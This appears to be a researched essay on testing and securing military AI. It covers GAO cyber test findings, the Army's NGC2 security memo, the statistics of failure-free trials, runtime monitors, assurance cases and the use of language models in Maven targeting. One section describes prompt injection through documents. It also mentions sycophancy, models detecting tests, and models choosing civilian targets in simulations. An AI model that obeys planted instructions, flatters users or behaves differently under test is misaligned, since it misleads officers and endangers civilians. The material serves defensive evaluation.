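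The defenders often did not notice the attacks. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. In several tests the logs recorded the attack, but the operators never looked at them. On another system, the intruder alarm was always red, so the crew had learned to ignore it.

Some programme officials objected that testers received more information than an enemy would have. Test organisations replied that real enemies don't face the limits on time and money that testers do. One test team had only 41 hours with a system, while Pentagon officials told GAO that a determined enemy could spend months or years. The testers have the better argument, since the extra information makes up for some of the missing time. In at least one test, they also faced a restriction that an enemy wouldn't, because they weren't allowed to attack the contractor's corporate network, which the weapon relied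 on.

The findings are old and concern systems that were still in development, so programmes had a chance to fix the faults before fielding them. The faults were in ordinary software, but they would also expose any AI model added to such a weapon. An attacker with an administrator's password, for example, could replace the model.

Later reports are less detailed. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) wrote in its fiscal 2024 annual report that the conditions in operational tests still "routinely" revealed new vulnerabilities. A year later, DOT&E had too little data to judge whether Cyber Command's set of systems for cyber operations would withstand an attack. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that Pentagon testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for evaluating weapons against AI and cyber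 threats. According to Legis1's summary of a June 2026 GAO report, DOT&E had 173 programmes on its oversight list and a depleted workforce.

The results have also become harder to follow. In August 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to the office's annual reports from its website, citing operational security. The files were still online on 17 August, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) republished them.

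### The Army's command-and-control prototype

The most specific recent findings concern Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new platform for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners. Anduril had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

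On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, set out its weaknesses in an internal memo. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) gives the main findings:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties.
- The system didn't log what users did, so someone could misuse classified information without leaving a trace.
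- The platform hosted outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 flaws each that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access and that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk". Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli on an apparent "rush" to add capabilities without oversight. The flaw counts are the least informative part of the memo. Unassessed flaws may include many false alarms, so an application with 200 of them isn't necessarily worse than the one with 25.

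Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version and that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing security weaknesses. Collins (2025) reports that the Army worked with the developer on the repairs.

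None of these replies contradicts the memo. Palantir answered only for its own part of a platform built by several companies, and Anduril's reply implies that the problems had been real. Such a review is also meant to find faults in a young prototype, but it is harder to excuse the Army for letting outside applications onto the platform before assessing them.

By the summer of 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters at an exercise in California that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Security teams keep scanning afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether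 someone had compromised it. The officials also said that security had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo.

These accounts of the repairs come from the Army itself, and there appears to be no public independent audit to check them against. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army's test command evaluated an early 2026 exercise and left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later tests. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2032.

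### Scoring and repairing flaws in classified systems

Auditors commonly rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how hard it is to exploit and how much an attack would harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. In version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account on the drone's maintenance laptop change the detection threshold gets a base score of 5.5, or "medium". A flaw that lets anyone on the network, even without an account, read every file on a server of catering orders gets 7.5, or "high".

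The basic scores rank the systems in the wrong order because they don't reflect what each system is for. Auditors can correct for this. Marking integrity as highly important for the drone raises its score to 7.3, and marking confidentiality as unimportant for the catering server lowers its score to 5.7. But auditors need to know how the unit uses the drone, and that may be secret. The scoring system also suits flaws in code better than weaknesses in a model, such as a printed pattern that fools the detector only from some angles.

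An authorising official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Chiulli had this role for the Army's prototype.

Researchers who find a flaw in civilian software usually report it privately to the maker, allow time for a repair (often 90 days) and then publish it so that all its users can respond. This doesn't work for weapons, because publication would also inform enemies. GAO found in 2018 that information about weaknesses in fielded weapons was typically classified Top Secret or higher. Pentagon officials who assessed these weaknesses weren't allowed to tell other programmes about specific ones, and some of the people who operated or defended the systems lacked the clearance to hear about them. Experts told GAO that designers could repeat a flaw because they didn't know it had caused trouble elsewhere. If two weapons contain the same faulty component, the team that finds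 the fault in one may be unable to warn the team responsible for the other.

Repairs are slow even when the flaw is known. In one test from GAO's review, the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials had worked out a solution but hadn't put it in place, and they blamed a contractor's error for this. Another programme was supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, though fully testing one could take months. Such caution is justified because a faulty update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some deployed systems also have to return to a particular place to be updated.

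The Pentagon's inspector general (DoW OIG, 2026) reviewed 12 of its own reports, dated March 2019 to May 2026, on how the department finds and fixes security flaws. The reports mostly concern networks rather than weapons. The department had carried out 35 of the 41 recommendations, but similar failures kept occurring in different parts of it. The Air Force did not always deal with critical vulnerabilities. Contractors that held military data were slow to find and fix weaknesses, even though their contracts required them to do so. In some cases, however, officials scanned products for vulnerabilities before buying or using them, which the inspector general regards as good practice.

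### AI tools that find flaws

Advances in AI have made slow repairs more dangerous, a risk the inspector general's report also discusses. During testing, one developer's latest model identified more than 10,000 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities and created working attacks on every major operating system and web browser. DoW OIG warns that attackers can now target a weakness within hours of it becoming known, whereas developing an attack used to take weeks. Programmes already struggle to meet a 21-day deadline, and even that is far too long against attackers who move this quickly.

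The same tools help auditors, who can check a new component on the day a supplier delivers it. They can also search the source code before a weapon enters service, while an enemy may have to work from the compiled program on a captured drone. However, an enemy doesn't need the weapon's code to find flaws in its free components, because anyone can download them. When the maker of a component publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, then use it against weapons that haven't received the update.

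Finding flaws faster doesn't by itself mean fixing them faster. Suppose an AI tool finds 400 real flaws in the attack drone's software, and the engineers can fix and retest ten a week. Clearing the list would take 40 weeks, and 370 flaws would remain after 21 days. The list would also be worth stealing. The engineers could use AI to write the repairs, but someone would still have to test the drone with the new software. A tool that searches code also wouldn't find a backdoor in the detector's parameters.

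## How much can testing prove about a weapon's AI?

Audits and red teams find faults, but a commander also needs to know how often the weapon will fail in use. Testers estimate this by running many trials and counting the failures. Even a set of trials with no failures proves less than people tend to expect.

### The arithmetic of a perfect score

Suppose a drone's classifier mislabels a civilian vehicle as a tank with probability p. The chance that it gets one vehicle right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n vehicles right in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need so many trials that a classifier with a failure rate of p would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

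(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to decide how many teenagers' faces an age checker for shops must get right. If one trial fails, testers need about 60% more trials to reach the same conclusion.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
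|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

To rule out a small failure rate p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs. That may be feasible for a small program, but not for test flights of a drone.

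To use the formula, somebody has to choose p, the highest acceptable failure rate. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the safety protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. By the formula, showing with 99% confidence that a system meets that target would take about 46,000 trials without a failure. Directive 3000.09 sets no comparable figure for weapons. According to a National Academies study for the US Air Force, users can be expected to judge an AI system against their own performance before they had it. If crews without the software misidentify 2 vehicles in 100, then 149 trials without an error would show with 95% confidence that the software does better, provided that somebody has measured the crews' error rate.

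The 95% is how often the test catches a bad system, not the chance that this weapon is good enough. If 20 contractors each submitted a classifier with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about one would pass the 2,995-trial test by luck. A contractor who could resubmit such a classifier twice would have a 14% chance of passing in one of the three attempts.

The same test can also reject good systems. A classifier that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than required, yet it has a 26% chance of failing the test. If the testers plan to run 4,740 trials and allow one failure, that chance falls to 8%. But they have to choose the plan beforehand. If they begin with 2,995 trials and extend the test only after seeing a failure, a bad classifier has two chances to pass, and their confidence drops to about 92%. Ray and Thakkar avoid this problem with confidence limits that stay valid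 no matter when testers stop.

### Where the assumptions break

The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and enemy action. A random sample of 299 could still show that the system fails in fewer than 1% of encounters, much as a poll of 1,000 voters can represent a country. This holds only if the trials are independent and representative, the system doesn't change, and the inputs are chosen at random.

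Results from a test range are often not independent. Suppose a drone makes 30 passes over the same vehicles on each of 100 flights. If the light and haze don't change during a flight, all 30 passes may succeed or fail together. In that extreme case, the 3,000 results provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out a failure rate above 3% rather than above 0.1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assessors need other evidence to rule out unwelcome explanations for a perfect score, such as the tests being too alike.

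Trials become unrepresentative when the battlefield changes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a simple example of how much the mix of test cases affects measured accuracy. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the real German ratio of cats to dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could calculate this by reweighting the results, but would need a count of the country's cats and dogs. Wiesbrock's main application is automatic trains, whose operator can count level crossings and foggy days along the line, whereas an army doesn't know how many of the vehicles in its next war will be under snow or camouflage nets.

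The overall failure rate can also hide a cluster of failures. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that learned models are more likely to fail on some inputs than on others. A rate of one in 1,000 might mean that the classifier misclassifies every snow-covered tractor, and that these tractors make up a thousandth of the test set. A unit operating in farmland in winter would see a far higher rate.

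A software update breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. The Department of Defense notes in Manual 5000.101 that even retraining on identical data can produce a different model. Strictly, the count of 2,995 starts again after each retraining. Repeating the tests on stored images may take only an evening, but nobody can repeat thousands of flights every few weeks. Engineers can argue that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged, and they may be right, but trials of the old version don't prove it.

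If an opponent knows of a failure and can recreate it at every encounter, the inputs the weapon faces are no longer random, and running more random trials won't help. Test results are also a less reliable guide to performance in war if the model can tell a test from real use, as some language models can.

### When targets are rare

Even if testing measures a classifier's error rates accurately, most of its detections can be wrong. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Its classifier flags 95% of the real targets (its recall) and 1% of the harmless objects (its false-positive rate). On average, it makes 9.5 true detections and about 100 false ones, so under 9% of its detections are correct.

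Let s be the recall, q the false-positive rate and π the share of objects that are targets. Then:

share of detections that are correct = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses this formula to explain why mass surveillance mostly flags innocent people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, derives a requirement from it. For half the flags to be right when one case in 100 is real, a tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a real case as a false one. When one case in 1,000 is real, as in the drone's survey, that ratio must be 999, but the drone's ratio is 95.

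For 90% of its detections to be correct at the same recall, the drone could wrongly flag only about one in every 9,500 harmless objects. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run it on roughly 28,000 harmless objects without a single false alarm.

Real operations can be more lopsided than this. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air defence batteries faced nine missile attacks while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. If a system had mistaken one in 1,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real ones. Many of the flights never came near a battery, so the real exposure was smaller. One Patriot did shoot down a British Tornado it had identified as an incoming missile, killing both crew members.

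A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. An analyst who accepts 95% of the drone's true detections and 5% of its false ones would be left with about nine real targets and five harmless objects. But a tractor under a tarpaulin may look like a tank to the analyst too, in which case the check removes fewer false detections.

### The Air Force's overconfident classifier

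In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a failure of this kind of testing, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program did well with a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time.

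The program's own scores still indicated that it was right 90% of the time, but nobody had measured that accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data. The problem is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it later processes. Thousands of perfect trials with the first sensor would not have predicted the result with the second.

Simpson didn't say how many images were used, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test. It would be wrong to treat 25% as typical. The more useful finding is that the model's confidence didn't reflect its low accuracy.

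More varied data would help, but armies have trouble getting it. According to Defense One, they may have plenty of overhead images but very few from other angles, and photographs of Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to collect than photographs of pedestrians.

Most of an AI system's failures can occur outside its intended scope, even if it rarely operates there. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) separates these failures from those inside the scope. Suppose a classifier fails in 0.2% of encounters inside its scope and 50% outside, and 5% of encounters fall outside. Its overall failure rate is then 2.7%, more than 13 times the in-scope rate that testers measured. Halving the in-scope rate would reduce the overall rate only to about 2.6%, whereas keeping the weapon inside its scope would reduce it to 0.2%.

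### Faults without frequencies

A red team looks for conditions in which the weapon fails, so its trials are deliberately unrepresentative. Ray and Thakkar point out that a counterexample shows that a failure can happen, but not how often.

In the drone exercise described earlier, the red team got the drone to hit a tractor in 4 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate of that staged attack could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. To estimate how often this would happen in a war, the team would also have to know how often an enemy will jam the link just as a tractor drives past. The team can't measure that, and the frequency will change if the enemy learns that the trick works.

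Counting faults doesn't solve the problem either, because twelve faults that each occur only through an unlikely coincidence may do less harm than one that occurs every foggy morning.

### Simulation and proof

Simulation makes trials cheap and allows tests that would be too dangerous on a range. A computer might fly 3,000 simulated attacks overnight. However, a perfect score only shows how high the failure rate could plausibly be in the simulator. The real rate may be different if, for instance, the simulated snow reflects light in the wrong way. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement.

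Testers validate a simulator by comparing it with live flights. The guidebook recommends checking the spread of the results as well as the average. This works for ordinary quantities, such as the distance at which the classifier first detects a truck, but works badly for rare failures. Fifty live flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%, so they can't confirm a simulator's estimate of one in 1,000. Some autonomy software runs properly only at normal speed, so speeding it up can make the results less realistic.

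Artificial images raise the same difficulty. Manual 5000.101 allows them in the independent test set. If one image generator produced both the training and the test images, the classifier may have learned the generator's mistakes, which would raise its test score.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of sampling and can cover every state a program might reach. It suits small, hand-written components. Engineers might prove, for example, that the drone's software never switches from searching to attacking unless an operator has approved a target. But a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If engineers prove that the drone never attacks outside its permitted area, they probably assume that its position fix is correct, and a spoofed signal makes that assumption false.

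It is hard to state what to prove about a learned classifier, because nobody can write a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like. Engineers can sometimes prove that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the label the classifier gives it, but that label may already be wrong.

Proof and sampling work well together when a program is simple enough. In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a proof covers 99.43% of the expected inputs, so the program can fail on at most about 0.6%. If a proof covered all but a millionth of the expected inputs, about 3,000 failure-free trials on the remaining inputs could rule out a failure rate of one in a billion. Without the proof, that would take three billion trials. Their prototype handles only programs that calculate with whole numbers, so it can't analyze neural networks. Of 601 programs in a public collection, they could evaluate 126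 from start to finish and obtained an exact answer for 59.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate component that monitors the system in operation and blocks or reverses unsafe actions. It is usually much simpler than the AI it monitors, so engineers can test it more thoroughly or even verify it formally. The Department of Defense guidebook allows weaker evidence about the AI itself when a validated monitor is in place.

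Suppose that a classifier fails in fewer than one trial in 100, and that a monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of those failures. Together they fail in fewer than one trial in 10,000. Showing each part separately takes 299 perfect trials for the classifier and 299 for the monitor, while showing the combined result directly would take 29,956. (The confidence in the combined result is at least 90%, since either test could mislead.)

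This approach may save far fewer trials than it appears to. The monitor has to be tested on 299 cases in which the classifier failed, and a classifier that fails once in 100 trials needs about 30,000 trials to produce that many. Engineers can create failures artificially, but then they have to show that these resemble real ones.

Monitors work best for limits that a simple program can measure, such as altitude, distance from a boundary or a label that changes during the approach. A monitor can't distinguish a tractor from a tank without its own classifier, which may make the same mistakes as the model. A monitor that relied on the model's confidence would have let through many of the wrong answers in the Air Force's test. Setting the limits is also difficult, as the analysis of the XQ-58A showed.

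The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. An attack drone can usually break off its attack, but a ship's gun that stops firing during a missile attack may leave the crew defenceless.

### Approval task by task

An army can certify a weapon for one task at a time instead of approving it for everything it might do. The Department of Defense guidebook compares this to people earning qualifications as they train. The drone might first get approval to attack armoured vehicles in open country in daylight, and later at night or near villages. A narrow task makes it easier to collect representative trials. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that it also helps operators notice mistakes, because they know roughly what the answer should look like.

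The comparison with people has limits. A soldier who can recognise a tank from the side will probably recognise it from above, but the Air Force's program mostly could not. Each new task therefore needs its own evidence. Showing that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts on each of ten tasks would take 29,950 trials without a failure, unless testers can show that results from one task carry over to another.

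Users also find new tasks for their weapons. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. Using an AI weapon for a new task in this way takes it outside the conditions that testers examined. A certificate limits the risk only if commanders obey it or the software enforces it.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. It argues that this would expose design weaknesses and the conditions in which a system is most likely to fail while the design can still be changed. The timing suits that purpose, but engineers will probably retrain the model many times between the award and the first mission, so an early certificate can't replace tests of the deployed version.

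### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines the different kinds of evidence. Its writers break a main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. To support the claim that the drone mislabels fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a tank, they would need 2,995 trials without an error. They would also need reasons to believe that the trials were independent, that the test vehicles resemble those in the intended region, and that the drone carries the model that testers examined. The Department of Defense guidebook also asks them to record "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument, and to answer each one. For example, if the drone was tested in summer, the arrival of winter would be a defeater.

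This makes weak assumptions easier to find, but it doesn't strengthen them. If the main claim depends on five separate claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Some of these probabilities will be matters of judgment, such as the chance that next year's battlefield resembles the test range. The guidebook acknowledges that the overall confidence is difficult to calculate.

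The writers may also start from the belief that the system is safe and collect evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, the equivalent document for accidents. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. The Nimrod's record over more than 30 years of flying had encouraged that assumption.

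## Can language models used in targeting be tested in the same way?

An assurance case needs claims specific enough to check, such as an error rate for one kind of vehicle in one region. Such claims are much harder to write for a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. The problem became pressing on 28 February 2026, when the United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran. Its forces were using Anthropic's language model Claude inside the Maven Smart System.

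### What Claude did in Maven

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite the Washington Post, which was more cautious. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which carries the Post's report, says that American forces struck 1,000 targets. Three people familiar with Maven told the Post that it helped with targeting and prioritisation. According to The Decoder, the Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets.

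The figure of 1,000 is therefore a count of targets hit. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) uses it the same way and reports more than 2,000 targets hit by 5 March. The number of these targets that came from software is not public, and planners may have chosen many before the war began. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days.

Claude's role is also unclear. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that separate computer-vision models find and label objects in satellite and drone images. Language models are added to Maven through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. They answer analysts' questions, help interpret an enemy's intentions, search thousands of detections for patterns and work with documents that users upload. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson,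 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list, which includes "target identification" and simulating battles. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists from damage reports. None of these accounts separates Claude's part in the ranking from that of other software. On 5 March, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using the model.

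The published measures of success are about speed. An unnamed official credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 people. Neither comparison includes an error rate. The exercises also aren't evidence about Claude, because Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic only in November 2024.

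Maven no longer runs on Claude. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against using the model for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, as saying in September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, confirmed in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Whatever the department learned about Claude's mistakes in Iran may not apply to the models that replaced it. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven,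 according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

### Why a classifier is easier to test

A tester can check a classifier's answers against a list, because each vehicle either is a tank or is not. If an officer asks a language model which of 40 sites to strike first, several answers may be defensible. Testers could still ask the model and several experienced officers which site in each of a series of pairs matters more. If two officers typically agree on 75% of the pairs, a model that agrees with an officer on 74% does about as well as another officer would. This result would be useful, although the model and the officers could make the same mistake.

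Users also keep inventing new tasks for the models. Maven includes a tool for ad hoc analysis of uploaded documents and another for building assistants. Testers might examine the summaries thoroughly, but those tests wouldn't cover an assistant that a unit later builds to recommend weapons.

A language model can give different answers to the same request because it writes a word or part of a word at a time and usually picks each one partly at random from the likely continuations. It may mention a clinic in one summary of a file and leave it out of the next. If 2% of summaries leave out the clinic, ten test runs on the same file will all include it about 82% of the time. Engineers can turn off most of the randomness, but a small change in the wording of the request may still change the summary.

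Vendors replace their models often. Michael says the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". They can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each user's request. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that such a change had caused the public version of Grok to praise Hitler in 2025. The Pentagon could keep both the model and the prompt fixed on a classified network until testers had finished, but that would conflict with its policy of adopting new models within 30 days of release.

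Finally, a language model's mistakes can be persuasive. A classifier gives a label and a score, while a language model gives paragraphs of reasons, which may read equally well whether they are right or wrong. Kane and Chaudhry warn that precise coordinates and ranked lists encourage officers to defer to them. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025), Karen O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center who now works for a contractor, points to another cause, sycophancy. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards agreement with the user. An officer who asks why a building is a command post may get a convincing argument that it is one, even if it is a bakery.

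### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the two. In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into a document, hoping the model will follow it. An enemy who expects American intelligence to copy files from a headquarters could add an instruction in tiny white type for any AI to describe the building as an abandoned warehouse. An enemy who wanted the United States to bomb a hospital could plant a line that makes it sound like a barracks.

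This attack is easier to carry out than one that uses a printed pattern, because it requires no access to the model's parameters and doesn't depend on distance or camera angle. However, the document has to reach the model, and the attacker may never learn whether it did.

Engineers can filter incoming documents, mark them as untrusted and prevent the model from changing a target list by itself. The last measure limits the damage more reliably than filtering does, but an officer who reads only the model's summary can still be misled. Testers can run each file twice, with and without a planted instruction, and count how often the summary changes. As with altered images, a count of zero shows only that the instructions they tested failed.

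### A test plan for one task

O'Brien recommends breaking users' work into tasks and building a test around each. One task might be to summarise 30 intelligence reports about a building proposed as a target. Testers prepare 300 such sets of reports. For each set, experienced analysts agree beforehand on the decisive facts, such as the date of the latest image, any sign of civilians and any disagreement between sources.

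| Measure | How testers obtain it |
|---|---|
| Omissions | Count the summaries that leave out a decisive fact |
| Inventions | Count the summaries with a statement that no report supports |
| Old or conflicting reports | Include files in which a recent report contradicts an older one |
| Missing information | Ask for something the file doesn't contain, so that "unknown" is the right answer |
| Sycophancy | Put a false assumption in the request, for example that the building is empty |
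| Consistency | Run the same file ten times and look for differences that could change the decision |
| Hidden instructions | Compare summaries with and without a planted line |
| Effect on officers | Compare wrong approvals and time taken, with and without the summary |

Many of the test cases should include old reports, because a preliminary inquiry into the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, blamed maps that still showed a military site there.

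If none of the 300 summaries omits a decisive fact, the testers can be 95% confident that the omission rate is below 1% on files like these. Running 30 files ten times each would not support the same conclusion, because repeated runs on one file, like a drone's repeated passes over the same vehicles, aren't independent. O'Brien adds that testers must ensure text from one trial doesn't remain in the model's working context and influence the next.

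Scoring takes a lot of work because people have to read the summaries. Many developers use a second language model as the judge, which O'Brien considers suitable mainly for simple questions with one right answer. Suppose 95% of the summaries are good, and the judge correctly marks 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It will pass only 86% of the summaries, and about two thirds of those it rejects will be good. A jury of experts makes mistakes too, but O'Brien prefers one for work that requires judgment.

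The test with officers matters most, because a good summary can still lead to worse decisions. In a hypothetical test of 50 files where the right decision is to refuse the strike, officers who read every report might take two hours per file and wrongly approve 3 strikes. Officers with an accurate summary might take ten minutes per file and wrongly approve 6, because they no longer notice small oddities in the originals. Testers who scored only the summaries would miss this. A commander might accept the extra errors when defending against a missile attack, but would be unlikely to accept them when the target is a building that will still be there the next day.

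Testers should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the system prompt or the surrounding software. O'Brien acknowledges that the first version takes a large investment, but testers can reuse the files. They also have to keep the files hidden from the vendor, as with any independent test set.

### The exclusion in Manual 5000.101

The Pentagon's main testing manual for AI requires none of this. According to its opening section, the manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense promises to update it when test procedures for these types mature. The manual took effect in December 2024, a month after Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks.

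The manual covers the Maven models that label objects in images, so testers should have an independent test set for them, but the exclusion leaves out the language model that reads documents and helps analysts interpret those detections. Testers can still apply the same methods to the language model, and the manual's measures of usability, workload and response time would suit it well, but a programme manager who declined to use them would not be breaking the manual's rules.

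In February 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon had given Scale AI a one-year contract for a framework to test language models on military support tasks, such as organising the findings of after-action reports. Two years later, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were still looking for a common way to compare vendors' models. Through a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT, they want an "evaluation harness", software that runs any model through the government's own tests on networks up to top secret (DefenseScoop, 2026). It should carry out automated red teaming, simulate poor communications and compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They also want tests that vendors can't easily game.

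MYSTIC DEPOT is a purchase of tools that could supply much of the equipment for the test plan above, but it neither requires programmes to use them nor sets a score that a model must reach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. Kane and Chaudhry criticise NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, for making assurance one of its four pillars without naming a responsible office or directing money to it.

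By early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published any procedure that fills the gap. The test methods that NSPM-11 ordered may stay secret, and the assessment framework that Congress ordered isn't due until June 2027. DARPA is still looking for basic methods. It notes that few tests account for how AI systems adapt to changing data, and it wants a testbed that can test a model using only queries and outputs.

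### Experiments on military tasks

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is the experiment closest to targeting. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises in three regions. The models acted as agents over several turns, and the researchers recorded how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and how many simulated civilian casualties they tolerated. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

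These rates are a poor guide to Maven because the models chose targets themselves, whereas Maven's operators are supposed to approve each strike. The models were also off-the-shelf, and all three are now old. The samples were small too. If each model played 30 games and the rates are shares of games, the lowest rate is 5 out of 30, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. The experiment does show that general safety training did not reliably make these models respect the distinction between civilian and military targets, one of the most basic rules of war.

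Other researchers test models' knowledge of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) bases its questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. It measures refusals as well as accuracy, because a model that won't discuss a lawful strike is of no use to an officer, and it reports critical gaps. *WARBENCH* (2026) compares nine models on military decisions and finds that closed models consistently beat open ones, whose parameters anyone can download. This matters to armies that want a model they can inspect fully and keep unchanged, because open models are the easiest to audit. A good score on such questions doesn't show that a model would notice the clinic in a file of 30 reports.

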